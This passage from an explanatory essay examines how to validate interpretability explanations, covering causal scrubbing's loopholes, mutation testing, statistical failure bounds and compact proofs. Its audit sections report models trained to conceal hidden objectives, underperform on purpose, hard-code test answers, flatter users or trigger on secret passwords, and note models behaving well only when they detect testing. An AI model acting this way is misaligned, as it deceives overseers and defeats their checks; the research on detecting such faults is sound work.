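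Chan and colleagues also constructed a false hypothesis that makes the scrubbed model perform better than the real one. In their example, a model is asked for the last bit of a scrambled code, which it cannot work out. On easy questions, a right guess gains 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. On hard questions, a right guess gains 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The model can also output "I don't know" for 0 points. Its best strategy is to guess on easy questions and decline hard ones, which earns 0.25 points on average.

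The false hypothesis is that the model outputs its guess on easy questions and the correct answer on hard ones. This allows the algorithm to replace a hard question whose answer is 1 with an easy question on which the model guessed 1, which it does half of the time. The scrubbed model therefore answers half of the hard questions correctly, with answers that come from the hypothesis rather than the model, and declines the rest. Its average rises to about 2.6 points.

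Chan and colleagues note that no honest researcher would propose such a hypothesis. But an automatic search for high scores might find one, and a less extreme version could hide a real gap elsewhere.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* recommends looking at the loss on each input instead of the average. In the example with the sums, the error changes by 2 in half of the cases, so the false hypothesis would be easy to spot. A commenter suggested comparing the scrubbed model's outputs with the original's. A reply under *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* objected that this would penalise an explanation for failing to reproduce random noise, which has nothing to do with why the model performs well. The objection is reasonable if the goal is to explain good performance, but an auditor has less reason to accept it, because a fault can look like noise until somebody finds the cause.

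The inventors of causal scrubbing address this problem by letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis. If an addition changes the score considerably, the original hypothesis left out something important. Their own parentheses study needed such a check. A vaguer version of the claim about the third head recovered 77%. A more specific version, which split the head's input into separately sampled parts, recovered 84%, although a more specific hypothesis should be harder to satisfy. The score rose because sampling the parts separately diluted signals that the hypothesis failed to explain. An adversary could have asked for the parts to be sampled together, which would have returned the score to 77%.

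This works only if the two sides' additions are compatible. Each side may rewrite the model's graph, and Chan and colleagues did not know how to combine rewrites that conflict.

### Dependence on the test data

In the AND example, b was 1 in half of the data. If it were 1 in 90% of the data, testing the hypothesis that only a matters would leave 91% of the answers right, compared with 50.5% when everything is resampled. The score would rise from 33% to 82%, even though the model and the hypothesis are the same. If b were always 1, the score would be 100%.

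Correlated features cause a similar problem. If features a and b are equal on every input in the dataset, a component that detects a will pass as a detector of b. Redwood Research also points out that the algorithm can only swap in activations from inputs in the dataset. If a hypothesis depends on a particular name appearing at three particular positions, the dataset may contain only one such text. The algorithm would then have nothing to swap it with, so the component would keep its original activation and pass without being tested.

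Researchers could generate more inputs with the required properties, but an unknown trigger is still as much of a problem as it is for loss recovered. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* concludes that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

### Other hypotheses that fit

Even on a good dataset, a hypothesis that passes the test may not be the only one that fits. Méloux and colleagues found many valid explanations for each of their small networks. One of the inventors of causal scrubbing later regretted presenting it as a test of hypotheses. He preferred to describe it as a way of working out a strong prediction from a hypothesis, which researchers can then compare with the facts. Under this description, a low score still counts against the hypothesis, but a high score shows only that one strong prediction came true, and false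 hypotheses can also make true predictions.

Shlegeris suggested testing more of a hypothesis's predictions. If the hypothesis is correct, any set of permitted swaps should leave the output unchanged, so a researcher could look for the set that changes it most instead of making as many swaps as possible. The evaluators agreed that this worst-case test would catch their examples of cancellation, but expected it to be a poorer measure of how wrong a hypothesis is.

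### Causal abstraction

Other researchers have developed a broader theory of when a simple algorithm is a faithful account of a network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) uses this theory to describe in the same terms many methods, including circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and causal scrubbing.

The basic experiment in causal abstraction is an interchange intervention. The researcher replaces a component's activation with its value on another input, makes the matching change in the algorithm, and checks whether both give the same output. Suppose the algorithm is a AND b and the input is (1, 1). If the researcher takes the activation for a from an input where a is 0, the algorithm's output changes from 1 to 0, and the network's output should too. Causal scrubbing never makes this swap, because the two inputs differ in a. It tests only swaps that should have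 no effect, while causal abstraction also tests swaps that should change the output in a predicted way.

*Causal Abstraction* describes scrubbing as a special case in which the researcher intervenes on every connection in the network. Connections outside the circuit get activations from random inputs, while those inside get activations from inputs that give the relevant variable of the algorithm the same value.

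Comparing the network with the algorithm directly also avoids one kind of cancellation. Suppose the right answer is the "exclusive or" of two random bits, but the network outputs the first bit, and the hypothesis is that it outputs the second. The network and the hypothesized algorithm are each right half of the time, so causal scrubbing can't distinguish them by average loss. A direct comparison would show that their outputs differ on half of the inputs.

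*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, ranks full causal abstraction as the strictest of these tests and causal scrubbing as the most permissive. A researcher working on a related method, commenting on Redwood's post, knew of hypotheses on which the two tests disagree but was unsure how common or serious such cases are. Causal abstraction doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. Méloux and colleagues used interchange interventions to match two different algorithms to the same network.

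### Axiomatic tests

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that both methods can neglect the intermediate steps of an explanation. They divide the network and the proposed algorithm into the same number of steps. The researcher must also supply two translations, one from activations to the algorithm's concepts and one back. A valid explanation has to satisfy four axioms, each on at least a share 1 − ε of inputs:

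1. After any number of steps, the translated activations match what the algorithm has computed from the input by itself.
2. Each step of the algorithm, given the network's translated activations, produces the same result as the matching step of the network.
3. Replacing all the network's steps up to a certain point with the algorithm's steps leaves the final output unchanged.
4. Replacing any single step leaves the final output unchanged.

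The second axiom doesn't imply the first, because small errors can add up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 1% of inputs, the whole algorithm could be wrong on 10%. With 100 such steps, it could be wrong on every input.

These tests count the inputs on which the network and the algorithm disagree, so an error on one input can't cancel an error on another. The result is also easier to interpret than a share of the loss. If 3,000 random inputs produce no disagreement, ε is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. This bound holds only for inputs from the same distribution.

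Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a published explanation of a network that does modular addition, and to a small network they had trained to decide whether logical formulas can be true. Each formula had ten clauses and up to five variables. They found that the second network first reads the clauses and then in effect tries different combinations of true and false for the variables, of which there are at most 32. Both explanations satisfied the axioms.

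The translations make this approach more demanding than causal scrubbing. A researcher who proposes that a component detects "prize" must also specify which activations mean "prize" and which activations to put back. The axioms also require outputs that are clearly equal or unequal, such as a chosen token, whereas causal scrubbing can work directly with probabilities.

### Use on larger models

Nobody appears to have published a full causal scrub of a large language model. Shlegeris wrote in his later review that there had been little follow-up. Redwood Research had tried the method on the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small and got results he called mediocre. The team gave up interpretability research a few months after publishing. He now doubts that anyone can produce very faithful explanations of models that aren't toys. Another commenter replied that researchers had used causal scrubbing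 with some success on very small models, including networks trained on modular arithmetic.

One obstacle to causal scrubbing is the amount of computation it requires. According to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), the method becomes impractical for even somewhat complicated hypotheses, because each path through the model needs its own inputs and part of a separate run. If a model has 24 blocks in a row, and information can pass through or skip each one, there are 2²⁴ paths, or about 17 million. A hypothesis that treats most of the model as unimportant needs far fewer paths, but a nearly complete explanation could not leave out that much of the model.

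Shlegeris also blames incentives, since the method is annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad, which gives researchers little reason to use it. In 2025, the circuits in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* still did not fully meet the standards of causal scrubbing, even though the models were designed to be easy to interpret. In early experiments, satisfying just one of the method's two conditions was much harder than satisfying mean ablation, so the researchers validated their circuits with mean ablation. They still regard full causal scrubbing as a goal.

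Simpler forms of the method are much more widely used. Miller and colleagues describe path patching, which resamples activations along chosen connections to test whether they matter. The circuit discovery method in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* removes connections one at a time if doing so barely worsens the result. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that causal scrubbing made resampling a common alternative to mean ablation. These methods take less work largely because they test only which connections matter. An auditor would also need to test what each component computes in order to trust a description.

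Barez and colleagues still name causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to validate causal claims. Shlegeris instead recommends judging methods that use a model's internals by whether they help with a practical task. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues ran such a test in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026). They edited prompts to find out what had caused unexpected behaviour in language models, then had AI agents predict the results of the edits. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that read only the transcript. The researchers did not score the tools' explanations with causal scrubbing, so it is unknown whether higher-scoring explanations would have led to better predictions.

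## Testing the measures with planted faults

To learn whether better explanations help auditors miss fewer faults, researchers need models whose faults they know. Nobody can list every fault in a real network, so researchers have to plant some. Software engineers plant faults in programs to judge test suites, and have checked whether the results carry over to faults programmers made by accident.

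### Simple faults and real ones

A mutation tool can make thousands of mutants from one program by following a few rules, such as replacing an operator, changing a constant, altering a condition or deleting a statement. Most real faults are more complicated than one small change, so engineers assume that tests which detect simple faults will also detect complex ones. This assumption is called the coupling effect.

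Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave exactly like the original program, so no test can detect them. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues point out in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018) that no algorithm can identify all of them, so people have to look for them by hand. If 10 of 100 mutants are equivalent and nobody notices, a test suite that detects all the others scores only 90%.

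*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) tests whether the coupling effect holds for real faults. The researchers searched the change histories of five Java programs and isolated 357 faults that developers had fixed. For each fault, they compared the developers' test suite with and without a test that reveals the fault. If the fault is coupled to any mutants, adding that test should let the suite detect mutants it would otherwise miss.

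It did so for 73% of the faults. Part of the effect comes from running more code. An extra test that ran new statements detected 28 more mutants on average, while one that ran no new statements detected only two more. Still, the mutation score rose in 75% of the comparisons and statement coverage rose in only 46%, so the mutation score was more sensitive to real faults.

For the other 27% of faults, the extra test detected no new mutants. Just and colleagues examined all 95 of these faults by hand and judged that better rules for making mutants would help with 32. They found no suitable rule for the remaining 63, most of which developers had to fix by changing an algorithm. In one case, a program checked whether the product of two numbers was zero when it should have checked each number separately. Computers store numbers with a limited range, so the product of two nonzero numbers can come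 out as zero. A test suite can detect every mutant of such a program and still miss the fault.

### Two studies that disagree

Just and colleagues then generated 35,141 test suites with automatic tools and compared those that detected a given fault with those that missed it. For 182 of 194 faults, the suites that detected the fault had significantly higher mutation scores, even when the comparison counted only mutants in code that both suites ran. The correlation between mutation score and fault detection was usually moderate or strong. In four of the five programs, it was significantly stronger than the correlation between statement coverage and fault detection.

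Papadakis and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion using 231 of the same faults and 68 faults in C programs. Most of their correlations were between 0.35 and 0.75 when the number of tests varied, but only between about 0.05 and 0.20 when the number was fixed. They concluded that mutants are relatively unreliable substitutes for real faults in experiments. However, their analysis fixes the number of tests and correlates a score with a yes-or-no outcome, and Chen and colleagues identified problems with both methods.

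For each fault, Papadakis and colleagues also compared the 10% of suites with the highest mutation scores with random suites of the same size. The high-scoring suites were significantly more likely to detect the fault in 138 of the 231 Java cases and 59 of the 68 C cases. In those cases, the average improvement was 11 percentage points for Java and 46 for C. A high mutation score can therefore be a useful goal for testers even if mutation scores correlate only weakly with fault detection.

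The correlations may be weak because few mutants resemble any particular fault. For half of the faults, at least one mutant had a similarity to the fault of 90% or more, meaning that nearly the same tests detected both. But such mutants made up less than 1% of the total. When the mutation score rises, most of the increase therefore comes from mutants that have little to do with the fault. A completeness measure could have the same weakness, because it averages over thousands of components and only a few of them may be involved in a given fault.

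The evidence for mutation scores is more favourable when language models write the tests, at least for comparing models. Across 13 settings, Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between the average mutation score and the share of real faults detected, and 0.83 when every suite had ten tests. Within a single model, the correlation was weak.

Zhao and colleagues also explain why mutation testing doesn't work on a program that is already faulty. Mutation testing starts from tests that pass on the original program, so a tester has to discard any test that fails, including the ones that reveal the existing fault. Similarly, planting faults in a network can show how well a method finds those faults, but not whether the network already had others.

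### Probabilistic coupling

Chen and colleagues replace the yes-or-no idea of coupling with a probability. A test goal can be a line to run or a mutant to detect. The probabilistic coupling between a goal and a real fault is

P(a test detects the fault | the test meets the goal)

The coupling between a test goal and a fault can be estimated as the share of the tests meeting the goal that also detect the fault. For example, if two tests meet a goal and one of them detects the fault, the coupling is 0.5.

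In the refund program, line 4 wrongly subtracts 10 coins. Tests A and C miss this fault because they use a 20-coin ticket. Suppose a new test, D, reveals the fault by using a 40-coin ticket for a train that is 90 minutes late.

| Goal | Tests that meet the goal | Tests that also reveal the fault | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run line 4 | A, C, D | D | 0.33 |
| Detect a mutant that adds 10 coins in line 4 | A, C, D | D | 0.33 |
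| Detect a mutant that always refunds 10 coins in line 4 | D | D | 1 |

Chen and colleagues use the highest coupling value, here 1, for the whole set of goals, because a suite that meets every goal must include a test that meets the most strongly coupled one, however many irrelevant goals there are. For the 231 real faults, the highest coupling was close to the actual chance that a suite meeting every goal would detect the fault.

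The same idea can apply to explanations if we treat explaining a component as the goal. If two auditors correctly explain a component and only one of them finds a planted fault as a result, the coupling between explaining that component and finding the fault is 0.5. We can trust a completeness measure more if explanations with higher scores include more of the components strongly coupled to faults.

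The highest coupling is less informative when an explanation is incomplete. Suppose only one component is coupled to the fault, with a coupling of 1, and researchers have explained 95% of the components. If the unexplained 5% are random, an auditor has a 95% chance of finding the fault. But researchers usually leave out the components that are hardest to explain. If the fault is in one of those, the chance could be close to zero, even with 95% of the components explained.

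### Networks built around a known rule

The most controlled tests use networks whose workings researchers know in advance. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the parameters of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. InterpBench is a collection of networks trained to contain known circuits, so that their parameters look more natural than those of compiled networks. Researchers can use these networks to check whether a method finds the right circuit, as Miller and colleagues did with their tiny compiled networks.

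To test whether auditors can find a fault, and not just the right circuit, a researcher could compile a faulty program into a network, such as the fare program with "more than 65" in line 6. Auditors would receive the specification and an explanation of the network, and have to say where the two differ. If they failed on such a small, tidy network, they would probably fail on a large one, but success would be much weaker evidence that they could succeed on a large one.

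In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained known rules into a two-billion-parameter language model. Each of their 720 versions answers yes or no based on ten named fields. For example, a model might break a safety policy only if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above 70. They trained some models to explain their real rule, some to give no explanation, and some to give a confident false explanation based on other fields. An AI agent saw ten questions with the model's answers, inferred a rule, and predicted its answers to 90 more. Some agents also received the output of one interpretability tool for the same ten questions.

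When the models explained themselves truthfully, agents that relied on those explanations did at least as well as agents with any interpretability tool. When the explanations were missing or false, methods that measure how sensitive the answer is to each field improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that most of the unhelpful tools mainly showed which fields and values were in the question, not which of them decided the answer. Similarly, a dictionary of features could explain most of the variance in the activations by describing the input accurately, without helping anyone find the rule.

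They also derive a limit on how much any tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output gives about the model's next answer beyond what the auditor can learn from earlier answers, the model's own explanation and the new question. If I is 0.02, accuracy can rise by at most 10 percentage points. If I is 0, even a complete explanation can't improve the best possible predictions. The limit assumes the auditor makes perfect use of the other evidence, so a real auditor might still benefit from the same information in a clearer form.

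### Audits of models with hidden behaviours

In 2025, Anthropic held a blind audit of a language model that it had trained to seek high ratings from the models that score answers during training, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The teams used several techniques, including examining sparse autoencoder features, so their success isn't evidence for any single tool.

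With only four teams, the true success rate could be between about 19% and 99%. The audit also used only one model, so it can't show whether a higher completeness score goes with finding more faults. Repeating it would require new people, because the original teams now know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues describe another audit in which people who could see only the outputs failed to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

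To allow repeated audits, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent and built 56 models, four for each of 14 planted behaviours. The behaviours included flattering users, inventing citations, and secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained two models on conversations that showed it and two on documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, using a milder method for one model in each pair and a stricter method for the other.

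The agent could always chat with the model, and usually had one extra tool. After investigating, it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any of them was right. They repeated this 16 times for each model and tool. These are some of the results:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up chats in which the model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
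| A helper model writes the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the models' outputs. The five tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessing. On models with the stricter training, these five tools lowered the average success rate by more than three percentage points. Sparse autoencoders made little difference on average for any type of model.

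They did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when users asked about specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoder features. But two of the tools that use only the model's outputs each succeeded in 15 of 16.

Even an accurate explanation didn't always lead the agent to the fault. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the test cases. The autoencoder showed directly relevant features, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that others have since surpassed, so newer agents may be better at using accurate explanations to find faults.

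The scoring also did not penalize false alarms. An agent that made nine wrong guesses and one right one scored as well as an agent whose first guess was right. That is reasonable for comparing tools, but an auditor would have to investigate all ten guesses without knowing whether any was correct.

### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

Researchers usually plant a fault by giving a finished model a short extra round of training focused on the unwanted behaviour. This could leave unusually clear traces in the activations. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) therefore used several ways to plant each of three behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military conversations.

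In their most realistic method, they built the behaviour into the data for one of the model's original training stages. They adjusted the training so that nearly all versions of the model showed a given behaviour about equally often. This also guards against planted faults that never affect what the model does, the counterpart of equivalent mutants in software testing.

One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. An investigator using it identified the behaviour 41% of the time on average across all the trained versions. The rate was only 11% for the realistic versions, and 16% for a further set of models that had learned the behaviour by imitating a model that already had it. Success rates on ordinary planted faults may therefore greatly overstate how well a tool works.

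There is no simple way to correct for this, because the training methods that made a behaviour easy to find varied with the behaviour, the tool and the original model. Mixing unrelated text into the training data, which might seem more realistic, made some behaviours harder to find and others easier. Changing only the source of the training data also affected how easy behaviours were to find. The best results generally required comparing the model with a copy from before the researchers planted the behaviour, which an auditor of a real model often doesn't have.

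These models had only about a billion parameters, their behaviours were harmless, and even the realistic method changed just one stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect faults from earlier stages to be even harder to find, but they didn't test this. Planted faults aren't always easier to find than real ones, though. Papadakis and colleagues mention a study of ordinary software in which faults planted by hand were much harder to detect than real ones.

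A planted fault can also change the rest of the model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends checking that the model reliably shows the planted behaviour and keeps its general abilities. In the earlier work it reviewed, researchers regularly measured how often the behaviour appeared, but seldom checked whether the model's activations still looked natural. If the activations look unnatural, an auditor may be detecting the unusual training instead of the fault.

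Karvonen and colleagues think it is unclear whether a tool's advantage on planted behaviours carries over to behaviours that arise naturally. They tested tools for reading activations on behaviour that nobody had planted, and the tools gave no advantage.

### An experiment to validate a completeness measure

AuditBench, *Pando* and *The Model Organism Lottery* compare tools. None of them correlates a completeness measure with the number of faults that auditors find, but similar models could support such an experiment:

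1. Plant different faults in many copies of a model, using several training methods, and leave some copies unchanged.
2. Have researchers who don't know the faults explain each copy, then calculate the completeness measure before revealing the faults to anyone.
3. Randomly give each auditor a high-scoring explanation, a low-scoring explanation, or access to outputs only.
4. Ask for a limited number of suspected faults, and count both correct answers and false alarms.

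The simplest way to make a low-scoring explanation is to withhold a random half of a high-scoring one, which leaves the quality of the remaining descriptions unchanged. But real explanations have gaps where the network is hard to understand, so the experiment should also include explanations that researchers had to leave unfinished.

The unchanged copies help show whether a reported fault is a false alarm. If auditors report the same fault in an altered copy and an unchanged one, the original model may have it. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their agent may have found faults that were already in the original model, which their scoring would not have counted as successes.

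Effort has to be part of the comparison, as suite size is in studies of coverage. Suppose the experiment gave these results:

| Total hours per auditor | Share of the network explained | Faults found with the explanation | Faults found from outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| 20 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Auditors find more planted faults when the explanation is more complete, but auditors who spend the same time looking at outputs instead find just as many, so the explanation doesn't help them find more faults.

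Chen and colleagues recommend measuring the effort of testing directly instead of counting tests. For explanations, that effort should include the time it takes to produce them. If an explanation takes 20 hours to write and 5 to use, auditors who have only the model's outputs should get 25 hours. If an explanation serves many audits, the time spent writing it could be divided among them. When the auditors are AI agents, researchers can measure effort by the amount of text or computation used, as long as they include what the tools use. In AuditBench, the limit on how much each agent could write didn't include the output of its tools, so the success rates don't show which tool gives the best results for the same total effort.

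The experiment would have to be large. Reliably distinguishing a success rate of 50% from one of 35% takes about 170 independent audits in each group. Repeated audits of one model aren't independent, since they all depend on how hard its fault is to find. Human teams could hardly run so many audits, so AI agents would probably have to run most of them, with a smaller human study to check that people benefit from the explanations in the same way.

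The analysis should calculate a correlation and also compare success rates at several levels of completeness. If explanations are like the test suites in several studies that Papadakis and colleagues cite, the benefit will come mainly at the highest scores. Raising completeness from 40% to 60% might then achieve little, while raising it from 90% to 95% might matter a great deal.

The researchers should also report results separately for each training method and type of fault, including behaviour that the model should have learned but didn't, because a completeness measure might predict success on faults from a short extra round of training but not on those introduced during an original training stage.

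## Measures that bound what remains unexplained

Some measures set an upper limit on how much could still be wrong, including in ways nobody thought of, instead of counting what someone has tested or explained. An auditor can't get this limit from experiments with planted faults. The oldest such measures come from statistics and can be used without knowing how a program or network works.

### When every test passes

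Suppose an auditor draws n prompts at random from those a model will receive in use, checks every answer, and finds no failure. If the model fails on a share p of such prompts, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is about 5% when p is 3/n, and it falls as p rises. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

After 3,000 tests with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. A service that answers a million prompts a day could still fail on almost 1,000 of them. Lowering the limit by a factor of ten takes ten times as many tests.

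The same rule gives the bound for Palumbo and colleagues' axioms, with disagreements between the explanation and the network replacing failures. It bounds how often failures or disagreements happen, but not how bad they are.

### Kinds of behaviour not yet seen

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a different estimate from ecology and applies it to fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Ecologists who have sampled a forest can estimate what proportion of its animals belong to species they haven't recorded. Similarly, a tester can estimate the probability that the next input will make the program do something new, such as take a new path. Böhme uses this discovery probability to assess residual risk, the probability of failure that remains after all tests so far have passed.

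The Good-Turing estimate of the discovery probability is

U = (number of kinds seen exactly once) / n

This is because any of the n inputs could have come last, and it would then have been a new kind only if no other input was of the same kind. U is the share of inputs that are the only one of their kind.

Suppose an auditor sorts a model's responses to 100,000 prompts into kinds, and 40 kinds occur only once. U is 40/100,000, or 0.0004, so about one new prompt in 2,500 should produce a new kind of response. Böhme calls 1 − U the sample coverage, which here is 99.96%. The remaining 0.04% could consist of 400 kinds of response that each occur once in a million prompts.

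Unlike line coverage, this measure doesn't require a list of everything that could happen, but it does require a rule for deciding when two responses are of the same kind. If every difference in wording counts, nearly every response is unique and U is close to 1, whereas if the only kinds are "polite" and "rude", U soon falls to 0.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that if no test has exposed an error, the estimate gives an upper bound on the probability that the next input will expose one. This holds if an error would count as a new kind of behaviour, but an error might not. The fare program from the first section follows the same path through its code for a passenger of 65 as for a passenger of 30. If each path counts as one kind of behaviour, the estimate will soon fall to zero even though the program still overcharges everyone who is exactly 65.

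Testers can also use such counts to predict how far the residual risk will fall if they run more tests, which helps them decide when to stop.

### Very low failure rates

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini asked whether anyone could show that software meets the strictest safety requirements. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that the immediate trigger for the paper was a requirement for some safety-critical systems to have a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour.

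By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once per billion hours would take three billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would reduce that to 340 years. If a failure occurs and programmers fix it, the count has to start again, because the earlier hours tested a different program.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, including how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, calculations based on a system's structure, and good engineering practice. They found that combining these sources would let engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not high enough. They concluded that no method at the time could validate such low failure rates in systems that rely on complex software.

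Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a developer can run millions of prompts in parallel. But a person or a program has to judge the answers. If an automatic judge misses half of all failures at random, the limit on the failure rate doubles to 6/n. If it always misses one type of failure, the tests give no limit on how often that type occurs.

### When deployment differs from testing

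These calculations assume that the tests are independent random draws from the inputs the model will receive in use. If the tests are drawn from a different distribution, but no input is more than k times as common in use as in testing, the limit rises from 3/n to 3k/n. With 3,000 tests, no failures and a k of 10, the limit is 1%.

Attackers make k enormous. If a model misbehaves when a prompt contains a secret password of eight random letters, random testing will almost never find the failure, but someone who knows the password can trigger it every time. Testers can search for failures as attackers do, choosing new inputs based on earlier results. This may find more faults, but the inputs are no longer independent draws from ordinary use, so finding no failures this way doesn't justify the 3/n limit. An auditor would need a separate random sample to apply that limit.

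The model may also behave differently during tests. Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center, writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that AI systems can already detect when someone is evaluating them. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, even a billion tests without a failure bound only its failure rate in tests. A bound calculated from the network's parameters would not have this weakness.

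### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) calculated such limits for very small transformers. They trained 151 of them, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head, no layers of ordinary neurons, and about 8,300 parameters.

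There are only 16.8 million possible inputs, so the simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on all of them. This gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but it takes a lot of computation and requires no understanding of the model. Each extra number in the input sequence would multiply the work by more than 64.

Gross and colleagues worked out how the models find the largest number. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number that is smaller by 1, then copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

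Researchers have used explanations of how a model works to write programs that calculate a figure from the model's parameters, and have proved that this figure can never exceed the model's true accuracy. The explanation shows which inputs the program can check together. For anything the explanation leaves out, the program uses the worst possible value, whereas causal scrubbing substitutes random values and averages the results.

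For example, they proved that if a model is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied sequences built from those numbers. This greatly reduces the number of cases to check. A shorter proof also uses the fact that the model gives little attention to numbers well below the largest, and checks only the worst case among them.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed | Unexplained dimensions |
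|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also group the much smaller numbers | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The last column directly measures what remains unexplained. It counts how many numbers are still needed to describe the model's behaviour fully, assuming the proof is right about the model's structure. Running every input leaves about a billion, one for each possible output on each possible input, while the second proof leaves about 16,000.

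Understanding can also tighten a guarantee without making the proof longer. The easiest way to bound the sum of two effects is to add their worst cases, even if these can't occur together. For example, one effect might be worst when the largest number in the input is 10, and the other when it is 50. Gross and colleagues knew which effects barely depended on certain numbers, and used this to reduce the mismatch. Without that step, the last proof in the table would guarantee 34.9% accuracy instead of 70.2%, for about the same computation.

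Across the 151 models, proofs of the same length tended to give tighter guarantees when the model's attention was closer to the simple pattern in the explanation. In the clearest case, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantees.

Unlike causal scrubbing, which can give a false hypothesis a score of 100%, a proof never gives a false guarantee. If the explanation behind the proof is wrong, the guarantee becomes weaker or the proof fails. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore recommend using proofs to grade explanations that researchers have found in other ways. A proof that the model is right on a given input also holds even if an attacker chose that input.

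The model can still fail on inputs the guarantee doesn't cover. A guarantee of 95.3% leaves about 790,000 sequences uncertified, although the average model gets only about 13,000 wrong. A proof also needs a mathematical definition of a right answer, which is easy to write when the task is finding the largest of four numbers but much harder when it is avoiding harmful advice.

### Unexplained noise

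Proofs become weaker as small unexplained effects accumulate. Suppose the explained part of a network gives the right answer a lead of 5 over any other answer, and six unexplained parts each raise or lower that lead by 1. If their directions are unrelated, the total change will typically be about 2.4, and the network will usually still give the right answer. But a proof has to allow for all six lowering the lead, which would make the network give a wrong answer.

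The same thing happened in the transformers, where the strength of attention depends on the product of several matrices. When Gross and colleagues replaced each matrix with a simple approximation, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. Larger models have more parts in which errors can accumulate. They left models with ordinary neurons to future work.

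### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center, which funded that project, doesn't expect proofs to work for large networks. Its essay *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof must allow for every way the parts could interact, and that proving the parts are unrelated is very hard.

The Center instead proposes heuristic explanations, which treat parts as unrelated until someone points out a connection. For example, one can estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros by treating the digits as random. In the example with six unexplained parts, treating the parts as unrelated gives a typical change of 2.4 instead of a worst case of 6. This estimate can be wrong, and researchers would revise it if they found a connection between the parts.

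To score these explanations, the Center adds up how much surprise they leave:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Both terms are in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits, so a fair coin landing heads has one bit of surprise. The first term counts the coincidences the explanation relies on, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems once we know the explanation.

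The essay's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each true or false. It outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, each output is as surprising as a fair coin landing heads, which is one bit, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
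| The last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three quarters of the time | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With all three patterns, the two halves of the circuit always give opposite answers, so the OR always outputs "true" and nothing is left to explain.

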